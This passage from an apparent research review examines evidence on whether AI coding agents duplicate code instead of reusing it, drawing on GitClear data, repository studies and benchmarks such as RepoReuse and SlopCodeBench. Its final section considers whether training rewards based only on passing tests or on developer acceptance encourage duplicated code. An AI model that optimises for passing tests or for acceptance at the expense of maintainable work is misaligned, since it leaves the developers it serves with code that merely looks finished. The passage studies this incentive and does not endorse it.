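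Most of the saving came from tasks involving several modules, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and returned to edited files about half as often. On tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it used 1.8% more, probably because the cleanup had spread the logic over more places.

Two tasks show why shared helpers can either reduce or increase the number of input tokens an agent uses. In one Java project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more.

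The average saving is not very certain. The agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner code in only 16 of the 27 tasks where the researchers expected a difference, and the results ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more. On six control tasks, which involved code that was the same in both versions, it used 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner version, which gives some idea of how much of a 7% difference could be chance.

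Comments may also have reduced the measured effect. Some of the cleaner versions contained thousands more lines of comments, which the agent had to read. When the researchers reduced this imbalance in four pairs, the cleaner code's advantage grew in the two pairs where the imbalance had been large. In one of them, a 1.2% increase in input tokens became an 18% decrease. But they ran only five trials per task and version for this check and made many edits by hand, so they don't claim that the main result understates the benefit.

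Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code-quality tool SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and wrote the tasks themselves. But they prominently reported that the pass rate was unchanged, which is not the result their employer would most want.

A bigger limitation for the question of duplication is that the experiment varied many things at once. The messier code had more copies, but also longer functions, deeper nesting and more dead code, so the saving could come from any of these.

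The unchanged pass rate also doesn't show that agents cope well with clones. The hidden tests checked whether the requested feature worked, and the researchers didn't check whether the agent had broken the repository's other tests. An agent that updated `parse_amount` and missed the copy in `orders.py` could pass if no test covered the price import. A direct experiment would put the same rule in four places, ask the agent to change it and test all four.

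Trivedi and Schmitt leave open whether small savings add up over a year of agent work or disappear as the codebase gradually changes. Each trial was a single task on a fresh copy of the repository, and they didn't measure whether the agent wrote cleaner changes when it started with cleaner code. If it did, a few extra duplicates now could lead to more later, and the harm would grow in a way that single-task trials wouldn't show.

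## Has duplication risen in repositories since AI assistants spread?

Copied code has become more common in new commits since 2020, according to GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code changes. Many of the claims that AI assistants fill codebases with duplicates are based on its reports. Academic researchers have compared projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that didn't, and their estimates of the increase are much smaller and less certain.

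### What GitClear counts

In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), Harding and Kloster sorted 153 million changed lines of code, written between 2020 and 2023, by the kind of change. About a third came from open-source projects, mostly Google's, Facebook's and Microsoft's, and the rest from companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, as DevClass reported. The report's argument about reuse depends mainly on these measures:

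- **Copy/pasted code** is a line that appears with identical contents in several files or functions within one commit. Keywords such as `end` don't count.
- **Moved code** is a line that somebody cuts and pastes, unchanged, into another file or another function in the same file.
- **Churn** is code that somebody reverts or substantially revises within two weeks of pushing it to the repository.

| Year | Added | Moved | Copy/pasted | Churn |
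|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.2% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 39.5% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 41.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 42.3% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The same report's 2024 figures (13.4% moved, 11.6% copy/pasted, 7.1% churn) are projections, though people sometimes quote them. Harding and Kloster had GPT-4 fit a curve to the earlier years.

These measures would miss the copy in the online shop. The original helper came from an earlier commit, so GitClear would count the copy as added code. Harding and Kloster suspect the true amount of copying is about twice what they measure. Calling the helper instead would also count as added code, because no code moves. The amount of moved code therefore measures how much developers reorganise a codebase, which is only loosely related to how often they reuse its code.

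Because the figures are shares, they can also fall without anyone refactoring less. If developers had moved as many lines in 2023 as in 2021, but the total number of changed lines had grown by 47%, the moved share would still have dropped from 24.8% to 16.9%. Harding and Kloster point out that assistants at the time suggested adding code, but never moving or deleting it. Such an assistant would lower the moved share by helping people type more.

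The timing also doesn't fit the AI explanation well. Harding and Kloster assume that 5% to 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022 and 30% in 2023, yet in each year the moved share fell by about 17% and the copy/pasted share rose by about 12%. Churn fits better, because most of its rise came in 2023. They report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and their assumed Copilot use, but it is based on a handful of yearly values, and almost anything that grew over the same period would also correlate with churn.

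### How large was the rise in 2024?

GitClear's next report covered 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. The share of changed lines that were moved fell below 10% in 2024, 44% lower than a year earlier, according to Bowley in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*. The drop was steeper than GPT-4's projection. For the first time, developers copied more lines than they moved.

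Summaries differ on how much copying has risen. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) advertises "4x more code cloning". LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code. But according to Maric (2026), *The copilot paradox*, the copy/pasted share of changed lines rose by only about half, from 8.3% in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts the share at 18% by 2025. It attributes this figure to the same dataset of 211 million lines, which ends in 2024, so the 18% may be another projection.

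These numbers may be consistent. If long duplicated blocks were rare at first, they could become eight times as common while the share of copied lines grew by half. Still, somebody who hears only "eightfold" will probably imagine far more duplicated code than GitClear found.

### The 2026 figures

In mid-2026, GitClear and the software company GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

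| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | Rearrangement of existing code | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removals of, code last touched over 12 months ago | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses signs of unexpected input | +47% |

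Of these measures, functional connectivity most closely reflects the choice between copying a helper and calling it. A 35% fall is consistent with assistants writing new logic instead of calling existing functions, but it could also happen if more of the new code belonged to small, separate programs with little to call.

William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that he was encouraged that duplication "didn't increase as much" and that churn rose only somewhat. He was more surprised by how widely the pattern had spread, particularly to the neglect of old code.

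GitClear must have changed the definition, the baseline or the sample between reporting the eightfold rise and the 81% rise. If duplication had grown eightfold in 2024, it would have had to fall steeply afterwards to end up 81% above its 2023 level, and nobody reports such a fall. LeadDev describes the 81% as a comparison with "pre-AI times", but the data begin in 2023, and Harding and Kloster assumed that 30% of developers already used Copilot that year.

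### Could a quarter of commits do all this?

About a quarter of the commits in the 2026 study are AI-assisted, and the rest have no known AI contribution. If the rest contained as much duplication as before, AI-assisted commits would need about 4.2 times the old rate to raise the total by 81% (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.2 ≈ 1.8), which is high but possible.

The same calculation doesn't explain the fall in moved code. If AI-assisted commits contained no moved code and other commits stayed the same, the total would fall by 25%. For it to fall by 70%, the other commits must also contain 60% less moved code than before.

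Part of this gap may come from commit size. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, studied 128,018 GitHub projects and found that commits made with coding agents are larger than commits by people alone. In a small sample described in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. But even if AI-assisted commits contained half of all changed lines, the other half would still need to have 40% less moved code.

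Undetected AI use could explain more of it. Accepting an inline completion with Tab leaves no trace in the commit, so the true share of AI-assisted code is probably well above a quarter. GitClear had no direct measurements of AI use for its earlier reports. According to its slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), the yearly level of AI adoption came from surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains.

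The projects in the sample have presumably changed too, since the dataset grew from 153 million changes to 623 million and gained a new partner. If more of the newer customers are startups, their codebases will contain less code over a year old, and legacy refactoring will fall for that reason alone.

GitClear also benefits from alarming results. Harding and Kloster end their report by recommending that managers monitor code quality with tools such as GitClear's. In a note, GitClear (2025) suggests ways to frame its second report, including "The year that copy/paste won". It also argues, reasonably, that companies funding AI have no incentive to explain its risks. GitClear has since published results that are much more favorable to AI.

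### Heavy users copy more because they write more

Those more favorable results are in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (2026), where Harding links AI use to individual developers. GitClear collected usage data directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code for 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial companies in the last four months of 2025. Harding compared weeks with no AI use to weeks with regular use.

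Regular AI users pushed 22.5 commits a week, compared with 4.3 for non-users. They also scored 4.2 times as high on Diff Delta, GitClear's measure of durable, substantive code change. They copied and pasted 4.1 times as many lines, so copying relative to output was about the same in both groups. Their churn was 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users, which is more than double what their extra output would account for.

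Harding doesn't believe that AI quadruples a developer's output, and gives three other explanations. Senior engineers tend to adopt AI early and commit more code. Startups also adopt it early, and their median developer already pushes 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large enterprise. People also use AI more in weeks when they are absorbed in programming and free of meetings. When Harding compared regular users' output with their own a year earlier, it was only about 25% higher.

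All three confounders could also affect copying. Harding suspects that senior developers recognise and remove duplicates, and predicts that duplication will get worse among less experienced users during 2026. If senior developers do remove duplicates, the tools could tend to duplicate code even though the rates of copying are equal. A better test would compare each developer's copying with their own from a year earlier, but Harding discusses that comparison only for output.

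Churn isn't necessarily a sign of bad code. Product plans change, and a developer may rewrite a rough first version on purpose. A revision could also replace a copied line with a call to a shared function, which would be an improvement.

### Projects before and after they adopt AI

A difference-in-differences study deals with some of these problems by comparing changes over time in two groups. If complexity rises by 50% in projects that adopt an AI tool and by 10% in similar projects that don't, the method attributes the difference to the tool. This removes the effects of lasting differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them equally. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool.

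*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did this for 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, compared with 1,380 matched projects. It dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file and followed the projects until August 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the method to coding agents, dating adoption by a project's first pull request by an agent. It separated 401 projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI editor.

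Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same agent data in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, splitting the projects by whether the repository contained any instructions or settings for AI tools, such as a file of coding rules.

The table shows the average changes after adoption. Results in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity | Duplicated-line density |
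|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters | +29% | +30% | +42% | (+7%) |
| Agent as first AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% | (+8%) |
| Agent after an AI editor | (−6%) | (+19%) | +43% | (−1%) |
| Agent first, no AI configuration | +48% | +24% | +53% | +15% |
| Agent first, with AI configuration | +69% | +14% | +27% | +14% |

Warnings are possible problems that SonarQube finds in the code, and complexity is its estimate of how hard the whole codebase is to understand. Duplicated-line density is the percentage of lines that belong to a duplicated block, usually of at least 10 statements or 100 tokens. The changes are relative, so a 7% rise would take a codebase from 10% duplicated lines to 10.7%.

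Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that increase was gone after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues used a second model to account for changes in codebase size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Projects with rising complexity and warnings later added fewer lines.

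The evidence on duplication is much weaker. The standard error that He and colleagues report gives a 95% interval for Cursor's effect on duplication that runs from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. Agarwal and colleagues find small, inconsistent effects on duplication and conclude that the quality problems come from complicated structure rather than copying. But in the reanalysis, duplication rises by 14% to 15% in both halves of the agent-first group, and both increases are significant.

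This is odd, because a group's average normally lies between the averages of its two halves, and here the whole group shows only 8%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues lost only nine of the 518 projects and kept the same method. They don't explain the gap, though some of it may arise because estimating each half separately changes which projects provide the baseline. An increase of about 10% falls within the 95% interval of every row in the table, so the results are more compatible than they look.

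Among these projects, complexity rose half as much in those with instructions for AI tools as in those without, but the change in duplication was almost the same. The comparison isn't a fair test of the instructions, since nearly all the agent-first projects that had them wrote them in the month they adopted the agent or later. Duplication rose by 31% among the 40 projects with the most elaborate setups, in which several agents hand work to one another. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that these projects use agents most heavily.

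### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

GitClear looks mostly at new changes, while duplicated-line density covers the whole codebase, including old code. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicates, and adds 10,000 more, 20% of them duplicates. The new code is twice as repetitive as the old, but the density of the whole codebase rises only from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of 9%. The same events could therefore produce a large increase in GitClear's measure and a small one in a difference-in-differences study.

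Density can also hide growth in the number of copies. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 that didn't. It counted architectural smells, which are structural problems such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. The number of smells hardly changed, but the code grew by 13%, so the number per thousand lines fell by 7%. A reader who saw only the density might think the architecture had improved. Similarly, a codebase that grows by 13% with a constant density of duplicates has 13% more duplicated lines to keep track of.

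The comparison projects weren't free of AI. Developers can use Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace in a repository, so He and colleagues estimate the effect of adopting Cursor relative to whatever other projects were using. If every assistant encouraged copying equally, this comparison would show little or no effect even though duplication was rising everywhere. GitClear's trend would show the rise, but not whether assistants caused it.

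*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), however, reports substantially less duplication in AI-generated files than in human-written ones, where 27.6% of lines were duplicates. The difference came mainly from code copied across different files. The sample contained up to two human-written files for every AI-generated one, which gave the human-written files more chances to match, but the difference remained when the researchers checked for this.

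Matching lines would miss Type 4 clones, though. Huang and colleagues looked for these clones when they found agents' pull requests more redundant than people's. Both findings could be true if people copy existing code while models write new code that does the same thing.

### How long agents' code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, and compared agents' code with people's in the same repositories. With each pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given time, agents' surviving lines were changed at a rate 17% lower than people's. If agents wrote mostly disposable code, developers should have replaced it sooner.

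That result depends on the agent and the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code from agents working under human supervision lasted longer than human code (hazard ratio 0.72), mostly because of Copilot. It found no detectable difference for Devin, which works more independently, but only 31 repositories had both Devin's code and people's, so the comparison could have detected only a roughly threefold difference in either direction.

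Agents don't look worse than people on other measures of early failure either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that people reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't significant.

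The survival studies begin when a pull request is merged, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict with Harding's ninefold churn. Harding thinks senior developers rework AI-written code heavily before review, which would create churn that studies of merged code don't measure. Merged code has also passed whatever review the project does, so it may be better than the average code an agent writes.

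None of this rules out harmful duplication, since a copy that somebody forgot to fix also counts as surviving code. People make 88% of the commits that modify code written by agents.

### Less stable releases

DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, uses surveys. It measures instability by how often releases cause failures or need unplanned rework. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% less stability.

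GitClear's note on framing restates this finding as 8% more defects, and Harding's 2026 report cites the same DORA edition for roughly 15% more. DORA measured neither increase. It measured release stability, and a configuration mistake or a rushed deployment can make a release unstable without adding bugs to the code.

In the survey for Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), conducted in June and July 2025, 95% of respondents said they relied on AI at work. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) highlights that higher AI adoption was still associated with more instability, but now also with higher throughput. People who used AI more also reported better code quality. The code may have improved, or they may be judging it by how it looks when they accept it.

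In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the return on investment from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), its message is that AI magnifies the problems of organisations that lack good engineering practices. LeadDev reports that the analysis again linked AI use with instability. Fixes that miss a copy of duplicated code could contribute, but so could larger changes or hurried reviews, and DORA's surveys don't separate these causes.

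### What field data can't show about the reward

There is reasonable evidence that new code contains more duplication than new code did in 2020. AI tools plausibly caused some of the increase, perhaps raising the density of duplicated lines in a codebase by around a tenth, though several of the estimates are also consistent with no effect. The evidence that AI adoption makes codebases more complex is considerably stronger.

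The field data contain almost no information about acceptance training. Harding and Kloster argued in 2024 that suggestion algorithms have an incentive to propose whatever developers are most likely to accept, while maintainers want as little code to read as possible. But they had no data on how any assistant was trained, and the trends they measured began before most developers had one.

Cursor's Tab model learns from acceptances, but the study by He and colleagues can't isolate its effect on duplication. They dated adoption by configuration files, which suggest that a project uses Cursor's agent features, and developers could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for those features. Any duplicates could have come from those models, from Tab or from the developers themselves. For the same reason, the lack of a significant rise in duplication doesn't show that Tab has no effect on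 it.

An outside researcher could get closer by finding an assistant that started training on acceptances on a known date, then comparing its users' repositories before and after that date with those of people using an assistant whose training didn't change. Cursor could do better still by recording which version of Tab wrote each accepted suggestion and counting how often each version repeated code already in the repository.

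## Do code models duplicate instead of reusing, and is acceptance training the cause?

Controlled tests give several models the same task, and the researchers know in advance which existing functions would help. In these tests, current coding agents often write a function's logic again instead of calling it, even after reading the function. The newest models clone much less code than those of a year ago, though, and one experiment found no clear harm to the next developer. The results are good evidence that models duplicate code, but they are poor evidence of why, because all of the tests used finished models and nobody trained two versions of the same model with different rewards.

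### Reading a function, then writing it again

Huang and colleagues, who studied one repository, could only estimate how similar two functions were. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, built RepoReuse, a benchmark for which they know which functions an agent could have called. Each of its 75 tasks is a chain of five requests to extend one of five established Python libraries. For each request, the agent writes a new module with three functions, and its earlier modules stay in the library.

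A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the tasks. It traced the calls between a library's internal functions, chose a few that fitted together, and wrote a request and a reference solution that calls them. The request describes what the new code should do but never names the library functions, so the agent has to find them. From the second turn on, the request also lists the functions the agent wrote earlier, with their signatures and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. Each turn is a new session, so the agent has only this list and the files from earlier turns.

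Ma and colleagues look at each existing function that the reference solution calls. They count it as reused if the agent's new code also calls it, and as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body during that turn. They count it as reimplemented if the new code doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls, excluding Python's built-ins. Functions that call fewer than three others don't count, so they would miss a copy of the online shop's `parse_amount`.

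They tested four models, each in two harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Over 3,000 turns, the averages were:

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that agents read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions that agents reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
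| Agents' own earlier functions that they reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Task chains with a reimplemented function so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Pass rates barely moved over the same turns, so a benchmark that only runs tests would miss all of this.

The third row is the most informative about causes. In every combination of model and harness, agents read at least 98.9% of their own relevant functions but still failed to call between 14% and 33% of them. Reading one line of a function counts as reading it, so some agents may have read only a line or two. But in one case, an agent running DeepSeek-v4.1-flash read a whole function and rewrote it anyway.

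That agent was extending seaborn, a plotting library. In the fourth turn it wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The fifth request was for summaries of centred values by category, and it listed `center_within_groups`. The agent wrote the grouping and centring again, in 262 lines, and passed all ten tests. The reference solution took 68 lines because it called the function.

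The agent may have had a decent reason. The task required `center_within_groups` to return nested tuples, which a caller would have to unpack before summarising the results. A human developer might have moved the shared logic into a smaller function for both modules to call, but the agent was told not to modify existing files. RepoReuse can therefore test whether agents use the functions they find, but not whether they would improve them.

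The reference solution also isn't the only good one, so an agent that calls different functions may not have duplicated anything. And the researchers deleted the libraries' own tests, which often show how internal functions behave. Agents in real projects can usually read such tests, so they may reuse more code.

The measure that rises from 13.8% to 50.8% is cumulative, so a chain that contains a reimplemented function counts in every later turn. If agents reimplemented a function in a constant 13.8% of turns, about 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth turn (1 − 0.862⁵). The increase therefore fits a constant rate, and later turns also offer more functions to duplicate. Copies accumulate, but agents aren't necessarily getting worse at avoiding them.

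The fall in agents' reuse of their own functions is better evidence of decline. But even that has an innocent explanation, because the number of functions they can choose from grows from three in the second turn to twelve in the fifth.

Agents reused library functions almost as often by the end, although they were reading less than half as many of the relevant ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents copied the calls from their own earlier code. If so, existing calls to a shared function can lead agents to write more of them, just as duplicated code might lead to more duplication.

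### What happens when agents extend their own programs

RepoReuse begins with a well-organised library, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty folder, so every bad decision in the code is the agent's own. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend the program it has written so far.

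In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests.

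Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. "Erosion" means that complexity collects in a few large functions. They first give each function *f* a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

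Erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and a fourth with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each and the large one has a mass of 96, so erosion is 96 ÷ 144, or 0.67.

The other measure is closer to duplication:

Verbosity = (lines that are wasteful or cloned) ÷ (all lines)

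A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and cloned counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. Structural duplication accounts for nearly all of the rise in verbosity, since it grew by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

In one of the worst examples, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program whose `main` function was 38 lines long and used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and read the options by hand. Each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches, and the model never wrote a helper for them. It can't have overlooked the code it was duplicating, because all seven copies were in the same function.

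The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, which averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' programs. Only 18 were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them was Hugging Face's `transformers`, which has a separate implementation for each family of language models, so a high score can also reflect how a project organises its code.

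Verbosity rose by an average of 0.0144 per checkpoint for agents and 0.0022 per sampled commit for people. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the human figure comes from up to 30 commits spread over a project's history. Of the human projects with enough commits, 68% also became more verbose over time. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same 36 problems, which nobody has done.

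The cloned code did little measurable damage within the benchmark. The share of cloned lines correlated only weakly with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.04) and its cost (0.11). The total number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). Problems have at most eight checkpoints, which may be too few for a forgotten copy to cause trouble, but this is still a null result on the harm that matters most here.

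### Can a prompt stop it?

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts to get better code. In one, they told the agent to plan before coding. In the other, called "anti-slop", they listed bad habits to avoid, including oversized functions and deep nesting. With three GPT models, the anti-slop prompt reduced verbosity by 28% to 36% and erosion by 34% to 58%.

Both prompts mainly improved the initial code, which then still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the anti-slop prompt. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average, and the agents passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

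The anti-slop prompt is an odd test of reuse because it lists writing "a ton of helper methods" as a bad habit. An agent following this might repeat code to avoid adding a function. But with the prompt, GPT 5.4's cloned lines fell from 7.4% to 4.7%, judging by results on the benchmark's public leaderboard that match the paper's figures for each prompt. Apparently the model can duplicate less code without further training.

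### The newest models clone less

The leaderboard, on the page for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, listed 34 runs in November 2026. The share of cloned lines ranged from 1.2% to 20.3%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Effort setting | Cloned lines | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 1.2% | 0.70 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | 1.3% | 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 2.2% | 0.50 |
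| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 8.5% | 0.70 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 20.3% | 0.75 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 3.3% | 0.47 |
| Composer 2 | None | 10.8% | 0.72 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 9.5% | 0.70 |

Several of the newest models are near 2%, while Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 to 4.7 were between 9% and 11%. These results count against the claim that AI models inevitably fill a codebase with copies.

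But cloning and erosion don't always improve together. GPT 6.1 Sol clones far less than Opus 4.5, but its code has the same erosion. A model can remove clones by merging them into one large function with a branch for every case, which may be no easier to maintain. The clone measure depends on the structure of the code, so it would miss many Type 4 clones.

Low cloning in SlopCodeBench doesn't guarantee high reuse in an existing repository either. The agent wrote all the code in these programs, whereas in RepoReuse it had to find functions in somebody else's library. Ma and colleagues didn't test the GPT 6 models, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

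### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Duplication matters less if it doesn't get in anybody's way, so two experiments had a second developer or agent continue the work.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used an agent as the next developer in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took real programming tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the contents of the functions that needed changing, and had an agent rewrite those functions from a description. If the agent's version passed the existing tests but didn't already solve the original task, the agent attempted that task twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human code.

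The agents did worse when they started from their own code than from human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 fell the most, solving 45.2% of one set of tasks when it started from human code and 32.0% from its own. The smallest benchmark had 16 tasks that all four models could attempt, so a single task changes its results by about six percentage points.

In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one based on human code 64% of the time. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the agents' own code was the better starting point in more than a third of these cases.

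Looking for the reason, Patel and colleagues found that changes to input checks and error handling predicted which attempt would succeed, while differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions did not. If the agent's version had changed either input checks or error handling, for example by returning a default value where the original code raised an error, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.8 times as high. But a language model that examined the failures traced only 21% of them to changes in how the agent's code behaved.

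The result is weak evidence about duplication because the researchers didn't measure clones. The instructions in their published example task name the existing helpers to call, so the agent has little reason to copy code. The benchmarks' tests also come from the same projects as the human code, so they may favour the way that code handled errors.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, almost all professional developers, to work on a small Java web application. Half added a feature, some with AI assistants and some without. Different participants then each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

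The people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The groups also didn't differ significantly in the quality of the finished code, its test coverage or how productive the participants felt.

The only randomised trial of the question produced a null result, but it can't rule out moderate harm because only 75 people completed the second task. The experiment had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of AI assistance and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

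In the first half of the experiment, new duplicated code appeared in 9 of the 39 AI-assisted versions (23%) and in 4 of the other 37 (11%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. Borg and colleagues also let people who preferred AI use it, so the groups weren't randomly assigned.

AI users extracted new methods about as often as the others, but they moved an average of 0.2 methods to another class, compared with 1.9 for the others. This fits a tendency to tidy code locally without reorganising the project, though a few developers who refactor heavily can shift such averages a lot. The difference didn't carry over to the next developer. New duplicates appeared in 4 of the 40 solutions built on AI-assisted code and 4 of the 35 built on code written without AI.

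The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. Adding a single feature leaves few chances for a forgotten copy of duplicated code to cause a problem. Agents that write whole features may produce a different result.

### Which explanation fits?

The failure to reuse code has several possible causes, and more than one could be at work in the same model. Each predicts something different:

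| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Limited search of the repository | Agents reuse a function once they have read it |
| Tool design | The same model duplicates less with different tools or instructions |
| Imitation of repetitive training code | The model already duplicates as much before RL, mostly in ways that are common in public code |
| Rewards for passing tests only | Duplication rises during RL in which the reward depends only on tests |
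| Rewards for acceptance | Duplication rises when the reward depends on developers' choices, mostly where they can't see the original |

Limited search explains only some of the missed reuse. In RepoReuse, agents were more likely to call a library function if they had read it, but they read nearly all of their own relevant functions and still left many unused.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, the model reused 68% of its own functions when the request included the usual short list of functions and what they do. It reused 30% when the request contained no information about earlier turns, and 29% when it contained the full source of the model's earlier modules.

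All three conditions used the same trained model, so the information an agent receives can matter a lot, whatever its training rewarded. But the short list came with an explicit suggestion to reuse the functions, and the full source didn't. Although general instructions in every condition mentioned reuse, the experiment can't separate the effect of the list from that of the suggestion.

However, the model opened about half as many files when it had the list, and it reused 50% of the relevant library functions, compared with 59% without it. An assistant that lists only some of a project's helpers may therefore make the model less likely to look for the rest.

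Changing the harness altered a model's reuse of library functions by at most seven percentage points, while the best and worst models in the same harness differed by 25. On the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, Kimi K2.5's share of cloned lines ranged from 9.8% to 12.2% across three harnesses. The design of the reading and editing tools is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of duplication, at least among the harnesses tested.

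The effort setting seems to matter more, but not in a consistent direction. At the extra-high setting, GPT 6 Sol cloned eight times as much code as at medium, while Opus 5.5 cloned about a quarter as much. Snorkel AI lists only one run for each setting, so a few badly written programs could explain some of the difference. Still, a model's training is the same at both settings and can't explain why its scores differ, so it is risky to infer a training method from any single score.

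The agents in SlopCodeBench were more than twice as verbose as the human repositories, and even projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average verbosity of only 0.21. Imitating code like this can't explain the excess, because a model that only imitated it should be about as repetitive. But models probably also learn from tutorials, coursework and abandoned scripts, which weren't in the sample and may be far more repetitive. None of these studies tested a model before and after RL, which would be more informative.

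Rewards for passing tests are a more plausible contributor in coding agents. The second version of the seaborn function passed every test, so it would have earned the full reward if the reward were based on those tests. In the Qwen experiment, the average pass rate stayed between 70% and 72% in all three conditions, although the share of chains with a reimplemented function ranged from 69% to 95% by the fifth turn. A reward based on these tests would have done almost nothing to discourage reimplementing functions.

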